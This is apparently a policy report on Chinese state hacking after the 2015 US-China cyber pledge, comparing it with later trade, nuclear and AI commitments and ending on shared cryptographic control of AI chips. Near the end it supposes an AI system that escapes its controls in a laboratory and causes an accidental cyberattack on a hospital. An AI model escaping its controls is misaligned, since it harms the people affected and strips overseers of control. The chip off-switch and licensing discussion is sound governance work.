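### The army changes its work

Xi had his own reasons to control military hackers. Elsa Kania, an analyst of the Chinese military, wrote in The Strategist in April 2018 that some commercial hacking may have been moonlighting or corruption by PLA units. Senior leaders may not have known how much of it there was or how easily foreigners could detect it. In January 2013 Xi promised to pursue corrupt "tigers and flies", meaning senior and junior officials. FireEye expected his campaign to reduce the private use of state hacking resources.

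Xi then reorganised the People's Liberation Army (PLA). Until the end of 2015, the General Staff's Third Department handled cyber espionage, its Fourth Department attacked networks, and another body handled much of the defence. On 31 December 2015 China created the Strategic Support Force, which combined most of the espionage and attack units with the PLA's space and electronic warfare units. *China's Strategic Support Force* (Costello and McReynolds, 2019) reconstructs the change from tenders, contracts, research papers and the numerical codes that the PLA uses to disguise its units.

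*China's Strategic Support Force: A Force for a New Era* found that China had mostly moved existing organisations into the new force whole, an approach the paper calls "bricks, not clay". The Third Department kept its headquarters, location and internal bureaus, and its director became the first commander of the force's cyber branch. The main purpose of the reorganisation was to prepare for war, and planners wanted units that could spy on an enemy's networks in peacetime and attack them in wartime without first having to regroup.

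Administrative upheaval is therefore a poor explanation for the fall in hacking. The operators seem to have stayed in their jobs, and FireEye's count had already dropped from about 70 to ten or fewer by the time the new force was created.

A change of orders is more plausible. Kania thinks PLA leaders may have preferred their hackers to build combat power. She cites Major General Hao Yeli, a former deputy head of the Fourth Department, who wrote in early 2016 about improving the image of China's cyber forces and countering the presumption that they mainly stole intellectual property. Hao's concern gave the army a reason for restraint that did not depend on sanctions, though American exposure of Chinese hacking had helped create the bad reputation.

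The anti-corruption campaign cannot explain everything the army stopped doing. According to Kania, the oil company CNOOC asked military intelligence in 2012 for information on American competitors. A ban on moonlighting would not have prevented this, because the request came from a state company and went to a state agency.

#### Did the MSS take over?

In September 2018, Segal wrote in *Is China Still Stealing Western Intellectual Property?* that much of the responsibility for industrial espionage had moved from the PLA to the MSS. Later criminal cases fit this account, since most were against alleged MSS hackers. Chen (2022), testifying to a congressional commission, lists the ministry among China's three most prominent cyber organisations, with the national police and the Strategic Support Force.

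The cases suggest that the army did not hand over its commercial hacking to the MSS. Prosecutors date hacking by the MSS in Hainan to 2009 and by its Jiangsu bureau to 2010. If they are right, the ministry was already stealing commercial secrets while the army was at its busiest, and may have carried on when the army withdrew. Analysts who had mostly been watching army groups that were easy to detect would then have seen a fall in hacking, followed some time later by what looked like a new participant. The Hainan bureau recruited more hackers in November 2015, which suggests that the MSS was expanding, but not that anyone had assigned it the army's old work.

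The change in targets gives the reorganisation explanation some support, because an army that had turned from companies to military and political intelligence would choose targets like these. Segal's *The U.S.-China Cyber Espionage Deal One Year Later* cites Kaspersky's report that Chinese hacking of Russia's defence, nuclear and aviation industries rose nearly threefold in the first seven months of 2016. FireEye saw Chinese groups send deceptive emails to government targets in Japan, Taiwan, Vietnam and Mongolia.

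#### Mattis's test

Less than two weeks after the summit, Mattis (2015), in *Lingering Questions over the U.S.–China Cyber Affirmation*, proposed a test of whether Xi meant what he had said. The PLA had accepted costly orders from the Communist Party before, including budget cuts under Deng Xiaoping in the 1980s and, later, the loss of its businesses under Jiang Zemin. Mattis reasoned that if Xi ordered the PLA to stop commercial hacking, outsiders should see a dramatic drop within weeks. If they didn't, the most likely conclusion was that Xi had never intended to keep the pledge.

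Hacking did not drop sharply after the agreement. CrowdStrike saw no change in the first three weeks, and FireEye's count was already too low to fall dramatically. But Mattis assumed that the army was still hacking at full strength in September 2015. If Xi had already restrained it in 2014, there was little left to cut, and hacking levels would have looked much the same whether or not he meant to keep his promise.

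### A threat that Washington did not carry out

The best evidence for the sanctions explanation comes from August and September 2015. Rollins and colleagues record that Obama said on 16 September that his government was prepared to impose "countervailing actions" to get China's attention. Segal and Laskai write that the sanctions could have hit state-owned enterprises and senior officials and would have overshadowed Xi's first Washington summit. Beijing sent Meng Jianzhu to negotiate. Scott Harold of the RAND Corporation reported in The Cipher Brief in 2016 that some analysts thought Beijing was more afraid of new indictments before the visit than of sanctions.

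FireEye's count dropped further in the same weeks. That drop and Meng's hurried trip are good evidence that American pressure affected Beijing in the short run.

FireEye's count kept falling after Xi went home, until May 2016, which suggests that the wish to protect his visit was not all that had held the hackers back. The threat of sanctions may have lasted longer than the visit, because the sanctions order remained in force and Obama had promised to watch China's behaviour.

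The threat was also likely to lose force over time. Mattis noted in 2015 that officials had repeatedly leaked threats against China without carrying them out. More than three years later, Segal and Laskai were still urging Washington to sanction the companies and people behind such thefts, which the administration had "reportedly mulled". By then the Commerce Department had barred exports to a Chinese chip maker in the Micron case, but that company was accused of recruiting insiders.

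The theft from Trimble in January 2016 shows how Beijing could have learned that the risk of punishment was small. Prosecutors took twenty months to bring charges, did not blame the Chinese state and announced no sanctions. Any official in Beijing who knew of the theft could reasonably have concluded that a few more thefts would go unpunished.

Nobody outside the Chinese leadership can observe how seriously it took the threat, so this explanation is easy to fit to events afterwards. The choice of victims is a better test, because fear of Washington should have protected American companies more than foreign ones. Segal and Laskai note that Chinese attacks increased elsewhere in 2015, particularly in Southeast Asia, and infer that the restraint depended on diplomacy. But the pattern would look similar if the Chinese army had turned to regional military targets. FireEye could help settle the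 matter by separating American from foreign compromises in its monthly counts, but it published only the totals.

### Industrial policy and the security loophole

China's industrial policy gave its agencies a lasting reason to want foreign technology. The National Interest's *Why the U.S.-China Cyber Spying Ban Will Inevitably Fail* (2015) cites the national science plan for 2006 to 2020, which called for innovation based partly on absorbing existing technologies. Many international technology companies regarded the plan as official permission for industrial espionage. The article also cites American counterintelligence officials, who said another state research programme, known as 863, provided money and guidance for secretly acquiring US technology. Three of the nine foreign espionage cases that American prosecutors brought between 1996 and 2011 had links to that programme.

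The science plan was in force before hacking fell, during the decline and after hacking rose again, so it cannot explain the timing. It does explain why hacking was likely to increase again once something else had weakened the restraint.

The pledge's wording gave officials a way to justify the hacking. China's 2015 National Security Law treats economic security as part of state security. According to Mattis, the Chinese system for collecting foreign science and technology is meant to serve national development rather than particular companies. An official in that system could therefore order the theft of a chip design for the sake of national development and sincerely believe that the pledge allowed it.

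Kania goes further in the second part of *Careful what you wish for*, in The Strategist. She found fairly little evidence of Chinese intrusions after 2015 that blatantly broke the agreement's terms. Because the agreement covered only thefts that a government "knowingly" supported, it may even have encouraged Beijing to use hackers whose links to the state were deniable. She was writing in April 2018, three years before prosecutors published their case against the Hainan bureau.

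The agreement's wording never changed, so it cannot by itself explain why hacking increased in late 2017. In *The Obama-Xi Summit and the Prospects for a Global Norm*, Burke (2021) points out that the United States under Trump began to treat economic security as national security, as China already did. Burke thinks this further blurred the definition of commercial espionage and gave people in China new justifications for it. Chinese officials had held their position for years, so the similarity does not show that they borrowed it from the United States.

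The loophole explains many of the known targets, such as the defence contractors and technology firms in Dan Coats's February 2018 assessment, because spying on them is easy to justify on security grounds. It explains the thefts from the Malaysian railway company and the Swiss chemicals company less well. If the Hainan bureau was following a legal interpretation of the pledge, that interpretation was very loose.

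The vague wording also weakened the threat of sanctions because it made a breach hard to establish. Beijing could expect Washington to hesitate when its options were to act on evidence it could not publish or wait years for a criminal case.

### Fewer thefts, better hidden

Segal and Laskai also describe a more cynical possibility, that Beijing never planned to give up commercial espionage and "just intended to stop getting caught". On this view, it was already replacing easily detected military hackers with more skilled ones from the MSS. The summit let it take diplomatic credit for a change it would have made anyway, and intrusions fell only while the hackers rebuilt their servers and tools.

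By 2016, John Carlin, then the assistant attorney general for national security, had agreed with FireEye that Chinese attacks had become fewer but more focused. Dave Aitel, a former NSA employee, had also noticed the change, saying, "You don't have to hack EVERYTHING if you can hack ANYTHING". He thought better hackers on both sides would make cooperation easier. By September 2018, however, Segal was warning that without significant resistance, China would probably believe it had reached a "new equilibrium" with Washington, in which it carried out fewer but more harmful operations.

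The APT40 case supports the claim that valuable thefts continued. The Hainan hackers took the Swiss formulas in the second half of 2016, when observers were praising the fall in Chinese hacking.

Concealment cannot explain the whole fall in FireEye's count, and it does not easily explain why the hackers reappeared in 2017. If they had learned to avoid detection, something must have made them visible again. They may have become busier or more careless, or defenders may have become better at finding them, and the companies' reports do not distinguish between these possibilities. Joyce's account makes it more likely that hacking really did fall and then rise, since he worked at an agency that could see more than any security company.

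Chinese hackers did become more skilled over the longer term. Jamestown Foundation's *The Cyberspace Force*, published in 2025, describes a marked increase in the PLA's technical sophistication and discipline over ten years. This gradual improvement could explain why the hackers were later harder to catch, but not why the count halved in the last eight months of 2014.

#### Harold's case for tactical compliance

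A later return to hacking would not prove that Beijing was lying in 2015, since Xi might have intended to comply and then lost interest. Harold, writing while the count of intrusions was still low, did not guess at Xi's sincerity and instead examined what China had given up by making the promise. China had not admitted to any earlier commercial spying, so it had not laid down what he called a "costly marker".

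Beijing promised to refrain from something it denied ever doing, so it could still answer every accusation by saying that it had never done such things. An admission would have removed that defence and forced Beijing to explain any new theft as a relapse. Without one, it could resume the theft with little diplomatic damage.

Harold saw no sign that China had come to regard private companies as illegitimate targets. The state controls the most important parts of the Chinese economy, so a rule that separates companies from the government made little sense to China's leaders. He reported that many observers suspected a change of tactics that was "probably temporary", and it did prove temporary. His argument explains why the restraint was fragile but not what ended it.

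### When restraint no longer paid

Ross Rustici of the security company Cybereason told C4ISRNET that China had made the agreement because it feared sanctions or tariffs. By his account, Beijing increased its hacking once Trump began a trade war, because it saw that its companies would suffer anyway.

Chinese restraint could give way even if Beijing believed every American threat. Suppose hacking American companies is worth 20 units to China, and American penalties would do it 100 units of harm. If Beijing expects a 50% chance of penalties when it hacks and a 10% chance when it doesn't, hacking adds 40 units of expected harm, so China does better by holding back. If Washington starts a trade war and the chances rise to 95% and 90%, hacking adds only 5 units. The same is true if Washington loses interest and the chances fall to 15% and 10%. In both cases China does better by hacking, because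 restraint does little to reduce its chance of being penalized.

Rustici's version has the wrong date, since the return began before the tariffs. Three days after the tariffs took effect, however, James Lewis thought the agreement had largely worked but might collapse under the trade war, according to Mitchell's *CSIS' Lewis* (2018). If it was still working then, the tariffs came first. Joyce contradicted Lewis four months later and had better access to intelligence, so the return more likely began before the tariffs.

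The dates do not rule out an explanation based on expectations. By autumn 2017 Chinese officials could see that a trade investigation was under way and might lead to tariffs. Segal and Laskai mention tariffs, limits on Chinese investment in high technology and the exclusion of Chinese telecoms companies as reasons why policymakers might have felt they had little to gain from the agreement. However, Chinese officials repeated the full pledge at the cyber dialogue that October. Either Beijing had not yet given up on the pledge or repeating it had no drawbacks.

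Burke suggests that Xi may have regarded the pledge as a personal promise to Obama that expired when Trump took office. The October 2017 statement is also evidence against this, and in May 2017, four months into Trump's presidency, Coats was still reporting much lower Chinese activity.

American policy also doesn't easily explain China's conduct toward other countries. Segal reports that a September 2018 study by the Australian Strategic Policy Institute found China was clearly or probably breaking similar commitments to Australia and Germany. Neither country was in a trade war with China. American measures may have removed one reason for restraint, but the hackers probably had other motives if they were also stealing from Germans.

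### How Chinese scholars explained the bargain

Chinese scholars writing in 2015 and 2016 treated American pressure as central. In *网络安全博弈与中美战略关系稳定*, a Fudan University report, Shen Yi (2016) writes that cyber security became a strategic issue between the two countries because of the Mandiant report, the Snowden disclosures, the indictment of PLA officers and American threats to prosecute Chinese companies. He adds that Washington wanted cyber security to be one of three main subjects at the 2015 summit, along with the South China Sea and human rights.

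His Fudan colleague Wang Xiaofeng, in *美国网络安全战略调整与中美新型大国关系的构建* (2015), was more suspicious of American motives. He argued that Washington was using the "so-called" Chinese theft of commercial secrets to justify new policies, and that it also wanted to limit the growth of China's cyber capabilities. Lu (2016), in *Cyber strategies of great powers*, a commentary from the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies, was more hopeful about the agreement. But he thought Washington cared most about commercial espionage, while Beijing cared most about cyber sovereignty, its right to control networks and data on its own territory. He expected the rivalry to continue and thought military competition in cyberspace seemed inevitable.

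These scholars explain why Beijing negotiated, but not why hacking fell or returned. Wang and Lu both treat Chinese commercial espionage as an allegation, and all three scholars wrote before the hacking resumed. Still, Wang's suspicion helps make sense of what came later. If Chinese leaders believed the United States really aimed to hold China back, they would have expected pressure to continue however well they behaved, and the tariffs would have confirmed their view.

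### Which explanations fit together

The evidence best fits a sequence of causes. Public exposure, the 2014 indictment and Xi's campaign to discipline the army started the decline in hacking. These causes are hard to separate because, if Kania is right, Chinese leaders may have learned from American accusations what their own soldiers were doing. The threat of sanctions then caused a further drop before the summit. MSS bureaus kept hacking throughout, usually against targets Beijing could defend as security matters but sometimes for plainly commercial ends. They hacked more when a specific penalty seemed unlikely and relations were worsening. The evidence for this last step is the weakest, because little is publicly known about what any Chinese agency was thinking in 2017.

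Some versions of these explanations are incompatible. If Beijing only meant to hide its hacking better, the sanctions threat did not make it give up anything it valued. American pressure also deserves little credit for the fall in hacking if the reforms would have ended the army's commercial hacking anyway. The two governments therefore have an interest in different explanations, since Washington would like to show that threats work and Beijing has never accepted that it had any such hacking to stop.

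Internal Chinese orders could separate these accounts, if they showed the date, the recipients and the reason:

- An order from 2014 that banned PLA units from taking outside work would support the anti-corruption explanation.
- An order from August or September 2015 that told both the PLA and the MSS to leave American companies alone would support the sanctions explanation. It would be stronger still if it said nothing about companies elsewhere.
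- Legal guidance on which technologies counted as national security would show that officials were using the loophole deliberately.
- Instructions to change tools and servers while keeping the same list of commercial targets would show that the restraint was a pretence.
- An order from 2017 or 2018 that lifted earlier limits and mentioned American trade measures would support the argument that Beijing no longer saw a reason to comply.

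Such orders may not exist in writing, or different bureaus may have received different ones. Security companies could run an easier test with records they already hold. If they sorted their old monthly counts by the agency they now believe was behind each group, outsiders could see whether only PLA hacking fell in 2014 or MSS hacking fell as well. A fall in PLA hacking alone would support the reorganisation as the explanation, while a fall in both during the summer of 2015 would point to an order from above.

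## How comparable commitments fared

Several things could explain why the 2015 pledge failed. Its wording was loose, outsiders could not check compliance, the threat of sanctions faded, and relations between the two governments got worse. The 2015 record alone cannot separate these causes, but other commitments can help because they differ from the pledge in only some of these ways. China made almost the same promise to countries that had not threatened it with sanctions, and it made other promises to Washington that were much easier to check.

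### The same promise without the threat

Britain and China agreed in October 2015, during Xi's state visit to London, not to conduct or support cyber-enabled theft of business secrets for competitive advantage. The G20 adopted similar language the next month, Germany obtained a comparable declaration in 2016, and Australia followed in April 2017. The British, G20 and Australian texts leave out the word "knowingly", so an accuser would not have to prove that officials knew what they were supporting. All of them still apply only to theft intended to give a competitive advantage, and none provides for inspections or a penalty.

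If the promise itself restrained Chinese hackers, intrusions should have dropped in Britain after October 2015, in Germany after the 2016 declaration and in Australia after April 2017. Nobody appears to have published the monthly counts by country needed to test this.

The Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a think-tank in Canberra, came closest. For ASPI's *Hacking for ca$h* (2018), researchers in Australia, the United States and Germany reviewed published material and interviewed senior officials in all three countries. They concluded that China was clearly or probably breaking its commitment to each, but the public evidence they cited was uneven:

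- **United States.** ASPI cited the US Trade Representative's finding of March 2018 that Chinese cyber espionage against American companies persisted. Adam Segal, who wrote this part, attributed the earlier fall to the anti-corruption campaign and the army's reorganisation.
- **Germany.** A digital industry association reported in July 2017 that cyber espionage affected 53% of German companies and cost them €55 billion a year. Those figures do not isolate China or compare the years before and after the declaration. The interior ministry listed China with Russia and Iran as the main sources of espionage and cyberattacks.
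- **Australia.** The largest loss ASPI cited, £800 million at a company later reported to be the miner Rio Tinto, became public in 2012, five years before Australia's agreement. The one later incident it named was an attack on the Australian National University, which is not a company.

ASPI may have gathered better evidence in its interviews than it could publish. More specific accusations followed. *Surge in China theft of Australia company secrets* (2018) reports that an investigation by two Australian media companies, published that November, found a sharp rise in Chinese attacks on Australian firms that year. The investigation blamed the MSS for Operation Cloud Hopper, the APT10 campaign against service providers. The next month the British foreign secretary, Jeremy Hunt, said that APT10's hacking went against China's commitments to Britain and the G20. Germany's domestic intelligence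 agency later warned that another Chinese group was seeking the trade secrets of drug and technology companies, iTnews reports in *APT 27 hacker group targets German pharma and IT firms*. In *Here to stay*, MERICS, a Berlin think-tank that studies China, quotes the agency's statement in its 2021 report that China used espionage in business and science to carry out its industrial policy.

There is no good evidence that these countries saw even a temporary fall in Chinese hacking because of their own agreements. This suggests that the promise achieved little without a threat behind it. But without counts from before and after, a modest fall in Britain or Germany could have gone unnoticed. Australia is a particularly poor test because its agreement came only months before Chinese hacking of American companies began to increase again.

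### Purchase targets that anyone could add up

In January 2020 the United States and China signed the Phase One trade deal, which paused their tariff war. China promised to buy $200 billion more in American goods and services over 2020 and 2021 than it would have bought at its 2017 rate. Under the agreement, official trade figures would show whether China had met the target. Outsiders could track its progress each month, as Chad Bown of the Peterson Institute for International Economics did.

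China committed to buy $502.4 billion in total. Bown calculated that it bought $288.8 billion, or 57%. That was about $14 billion less than if it had matched its 2017 purchases in both years.

The two governments still disagreed about who was at fault. In an April 2025 white paper, the Chinese government maintained that it had honoured the deal and that the United States had not. The pandemic kept Chinese tourists and students at home, which cut American exports of services, and Boeing delivered few aircraft while regulators kept its 737 MAX grounded. Bown thought the targets had been unrealistic from the start.

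The Phase One deal let a government respond with measures such as tariffs if its complaints failed. The Biden administration kept the existing tariffs but imposed no new ones over the purchase shortfall. The US Trade Representative opened a formal investigation only in October 2025, nearly four years after the purchase period ended and days before Trump was due to meet Xi. Phase One's outcome was far easier to measure than hacking, but this did not make Washington quicker to impose a penalty.

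Governments still favor numerical targets. At the May 2026 summit, China agreed to buy $17 billion of American farm products a year through 2028 and approved an initial purchase of 200 Boeing aircraft, Commersant reports.

### Human control of nuclear weapons

Joe Biden and Xi met in Lima on 16 November 2024 and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their accounts of the meeting, but they announced no definition of "human control", procedure for checking it or penalty for a breach. The statement covers the final decision but not how far software may filter warnings or recommend targets before a person decides.

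Outsiders have almost no way to check whether the United States and China are keeping their commitment to human control over the use of nuclear weapons. Governments guard their nuclear command systems closely, and a system that requires human approval may look the same from outside as one that does not. There is no public sign that either government has broken the commitment. But neither had announced a plan to let a machine decide, so keeping it has probably required no change.

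Two years later, Trump and Xi apparently extended the idea to other weapons. After their meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" made by AI. He also said that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions" (*Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, The Straits Times). The two rules could differ in practice, since a ship's gun that fires by itself at an incoming missile would break the first but perhaps not the second.

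No written statement released after the talks included Trump and Xi's agreement to keep humans in control of military AI, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. "SI", short for super intelligence, is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think-tank, told the broadcaster that China's army wants AI to speed up its military decisions. He warned that without clear limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

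### The truce on rare earths

The 2025 trade truce covers goods that manufacturers would soon miss if deliveries stopped. China had banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States in December 2024, after the Biden administration tightened controls on chips. In April 2025, as Trump raised tariffs, China imposed export controls on seven rare earths, and it added further restrictions in October. Later that month, Trump and Xi reached an understanding in Busan, South Korea. The United States granted tariff relief, and China suspended the minerals ban and the October restrictions for a year.

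Governments publish their tariffs and suspension notices, and importers know whether their shipments arrive, but licensing is harder to observe. Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund points out in Voice of America's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) that China's general licensing requirements remain in force. Officials can therefore delay an application without announcing a new restriction, and the buyer may not know whether the delay is deliberate. In May 2026 China was still promising to address American concerns about rare-earth shortages, according to the White House fact sheet that Commersant describes.

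The main terms still held in late November 2026. At summits earlier that year, the two governments had agreed to extend the truce until 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. On 24 November, China extended its suspension of the minerals ban until 27 January. It kept its separate ban on selling dual-use goods to American military users, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026).

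Both governments can punish a breach quickly, which may be why the trade truce has lasted. *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that China accounts for 99% of the world's primary low-purity gallium and that its export controls helped push Washington to back down in the 2025 trade war. Washington can raise tariffs or restrict chips. Neither government has to prove who ordered a breach, or why, before it acts. When the two reached the cyber agreement in 2015, only Washington was threatening penalties.

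The truce may also have weakened deterrence against hacking. In December 2025 the Trump administration paused plans to sanction China over Salt Typhoon, a hacking campaign that may have exposed nearly every American's phone data. CSIS reports that officials feared sanctions would damage the trade deal. The 2015 pledge does not cover this kind of espionage, but the pause shows that the administration was willing to delay punishing hackers to protect the deal.

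### American reversals

Chinese writers also have grounds for doubting Washington's word. In a June 2019 white paper, the Chinese government accused the United States of backtracking three times during trade talks. In the clearest example, the two governments issued a joint statement on trade on 19 May 2018, and Steven Mnuchin, then treasury secretary, said the next day that the trade war was on hold. On 29 May the White House announced it would go ahead with tariffs on $50 billion of Chinese goods, and the first of them took effect in July.

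A similar dispute arose in November 2026. Three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese access to advanced AI chips through data centres in other countries. China's commerce ministry said the new rules violated understandings between the two leaders, and it threatened countermeasures. In Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), He Weiwen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think-tank, says Washington must take concrete steps to address the problems it has introduced. Six days after the summit, Washington announced plans for a 20% tariff on China while the truce was still in force.

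The ministry's accusation is hard to test because the ministry did not identify a published commitment that the chip rules broke. After the May summit, US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer had said that the two sides did not discuss chip export controls, according to CSIS. Some American reversals have favoured China. In December 2025, Trump signalled that the chip company Nvidia could sell China the H200, a more advanced AI chip than Washington had previously allowed. By May 2026, reportedly none had reached China because Beijing had restricted purchases.

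The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* attributes the latest chip restrictions to divisions within the Trump administration. It quotes Zhu Feng of Nanjing University, who expects summits to bring no substantive change and sees no reason for "excessive illusions". Some Americans are equally doubtful about China. In *Xi Comes to Washington*, a paper for the conservative Heritage Foundation, Harding (2026) wanted to judge the September summit partly by whether China made measurable progress on its earlier commitments.

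Changes in tariffs and export rules are much easier to detect than hacking because the US government has to publish them. Chinese officials can read a new chip rule the day it appears, but they cannot predict whether the United States will keep a promise after a dispute inside the administration or a change of president.

### The AI dialogue since September 2026

The two governments described the AI dialogue differently from the start. After the May 2026 summit, Beijing said they had agreed to hold formal talks on AI governance (South China Morning Post, 2026), but Washington issued no similar statement at the time. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reports that their teams discussed AI during trade consultations in September. The summit that followed ended without a formal AI agreement, according to *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and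 Murphy, 2026). But the White House said a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

An analysis from Fudan University cites reports that trade negotiators now coordinate most AI issues, whereas the first round of AI talks took a diplomatic and scientific approach. Trade officials meet often, so this arrangement gives AI a fairly stable channel, but a breakdown in the trade truce could also interrupt the AI talks.

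Neither government appears to have announced a separate session of the dialogue between the September summit and late November. Bessent had said before the Shenzhen meeting that it would advance the dialogue, according to Business Standard's *US, China must stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation, rivalry* (2026). At the meeting, Xi called for closer communication on AI risks, and the Chinese account included a promise of more cooperation. Trade talks progressed more visibly. The new Board of Trade first met by video on 13 November, and its agriculture group met in Beijing on 23 and 24 November, according to News' *China, US hold 1st farm trade talks under Board of Trade* (2026).

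The dialogue has produced no published commitment that would let either government verify how the other builds or uses AI. Bessent expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, and said they had agreed on a direct channel for reporting serious incidents. The channel could eventually allow some conduct to be checked. Paul Triolo, a technology policy consultant, explains in Voice of America's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each country would first need to make its own companies report incidents. The governments would then need to agree on how serious an incident must be before one notifies the other.

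Even with a clear threshold, each government could check only some of the other's reporting. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution gives the example of an accidental AI-driven cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. If a Chinese company's system did this in the United States, American investigators might trace it and find out whether Beijing had sent a warning. If the system escaped its controls in a Chinese laboratory and staff stopped it there, Washington might never learn that Beijing had failed to report it. China would have the same problem with an incident in an American laboratory.

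### The cases side by side

| Commitment | Clarity | Who can observe compliance | Penalty | Outcome by late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 US–China pledge | Low, especially on intent and support | Security companies see some break-ins; intelligence agencies may see orders | A sanctions threat that faded | Hacking fell and later increased; probable breaches |
| Pledges to Britain, Germany, the G20 and Australia | Low, for similar reasons | Much the same observers | None specified | No measured fall; later accusations of theft |
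| Phase One purchases | High, with dollar targets | Anyone with trade data | Tariffs possible but not imposed for the shortfall | China bought 57% of the total |
| 2024 nuclear statement | Moderate, since "human control" has no definition | Almost nobody outside each government | None | No known breach or proof of compliance |
| 2025 trade truce | High for tariffs and suspensions, low for licence delays | Importers and readers of official notices | Rapid retaliation by either side | Main terms held, with complaints about shortages and chip rules |
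| 2026 AI dialogue | Low | Anyone can see announced meetings; victims may detect some incidents | None announced | Leaders discussed AI; no separate session announced |

The comparison suggests that being able to observe a breach is not enough to ensure compliance. Phase One was the easiest commitment to measure, but China missed its target by a wide margin. The truce has done better, perhaps because each government can retaliate quickly, though it was only 13 months old in late November and could end on 10 January.

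Six cases are too few to separate the effects of clarity, observability and penalties. Even if each of these could only be high or low, there would be eight possible combinations. The commitments also differed in how much they demanded, from buying another $200 billion of goods and services to keeping a human in charge of nuclear weapons, which may require no change at all. The cases are also not independent, because the parallel pledges copied much of the 2015 wording and the trade truce helped postpone sanctions for hacking. Only the truce combines compliance that outsiders can largely observe with rapid penalties on both sides, so any lesson about that combination depends on one agreement that has not yet ended.

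## What shared AI chip keys would require of each government

Shared control of AI chips might build quick penalties into hardware, like those both governments hold under the 2025 trade truce. A chip would run only with both governments' approval, so either could keep it from running by withholding approval. They would approve by signing with a chip governance key, a secret cryptographic key whose signature an AI chip requires before it accepts certain firmware, licences or limits. If each government held part of the key, neither could sign alone. But one could still steal the other's part or build a backdoor into the chip, so each would have to rely on some of the other's promises.

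### How a chip checks a signature

A digital signature relies on a pair of keys. The signer uses a private key, which stays secret, to compute a signature for a particular file. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the signature came from the private key and that nobody has altered the file. The chip stores only the public key, so taking the chip apart does not reveal the private key.

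Many chips already make this check on their firmware, the low-level software that controls their basic functions:

1. At start-up, the chip reads the firmware and its signature.
2. It tests the signature with a public key that the manufacturer built in.
3. It compares the firmware's version number with a stored minimum that can only rise, so the owner can't go back to an older version.
4. It starts only if both checks succeed.

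An operating licence would also limit how much a chip could be used. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) describes a licence as a small file that identifies one chip, carries a serial number and permits a certain number of clock cycles. The chip checks that the licence is for that chip, that the serial number is higher than any it has used before, and that the regulator's signature is valid. It then adds the permitted cycles to a meter, which counts down as the chip runs. When the meter reaches zero, the chip stops and requests another licence. Petrie's sample licence allows a million billion cycles, which a chip running at two billion cycles a second would use up in just under six days.

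Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes a sturdier version. The chip sends a new random number with each licence request, and the authority signs a licence that works only for that number. Thousands of small circuits each check the licence separately, and each controls an operation the chip needs. Ten thousand of them would take up about 0.5% of an Nvidia H100 AI chip. Every circuit starts with no usage allowance when the chip powers on, because nobody can reliably send an "off" command to a chip that is offline in an unknown location.

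Attestation works in the opposite direction from a licence, which sets how much the chip may do. The chip uses its own private key to sign a statement about its identity, firmware or configuration, and an outsider checks the statement against the manufacturer's records. This lets a government find out whether the chip is running the agreed firmware.

Attestation can also help locate a chip. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains that a trusted server at a known place sends the chip a signal, and the chip replies with its authenticated identity. The delay limits how far away the chip can be, since no signal travels faster than light. If the round trip takes ten milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away.

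Even a perfect attestation would not always show why the chips were being used. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* gives the example of chips used to search a computer system for security flaws. The hardware cannot detect whether the user intends to repair the flaws or exploit them.

### What a key-holder could do

The holder of a licence key could let a chip run for a limited time, then disable it by not renewing the licence. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes a milder scheme, in which the chip slows to 1% of its normal performance when its licence expires.

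The holder of a firmware key could change the rules that govern how a chip can be used. New firmware might cap the computation used to train one model, restrict how many chips can work together, or lock a chip unless its location is verified to be in an approved region.

In Petrie's 2024 design, the regulator's public key sits inside firmware that the manufacturer signs, so the firmware key is more powerful than the licence key. If Washington and Beijing divided only the licence key for an American chip, the manufacturer could still change the licensing rules in an update, and Beijing would have to trust a company that must obey American law. Joint custody would therefore have to cover both keys. Petrie's later design builds the public key permanently into the circuits, which protects it from updates but makes it impossible to replace if the matching private key is stolen. He suggests using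 different keys for different batches of chips, so that one theft would expose only some of them.

Signing may also require the two governments to share information. A basic licence needs only a chip's identity and an allowance, but to approve a training run, the signers need to know what it involves. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) warns that anyone who holds a veto would have to learn the relevant features of the run, and that this information would have to be limited very carefully. An American laboratory would in effect have to describe its next model to Beijing, and a Chinese laboratory would have to describe its own to Washington.

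### What existed by late 2026

*Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Washington think-tank CNAS, found that chips from AMD, Apple, Intel and Nvidia already have many of the necessary features. Apple uses such features to keep unauthorised applications off iPhones, and Google uses them to check remotely that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centres. Nvidia's H100 checks firmware signatures, blocks a return to older versions and can attest to its state. Intel has a product that unlocks chip features under licence.

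Nvidia also has a tool, Fleet Intelligence, that verifies which chips a customer has and where they are. In late November 2026 the company said the tool covered more than 100,000 data-centre processors and that some overseas cloud providers would have to use it, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*.

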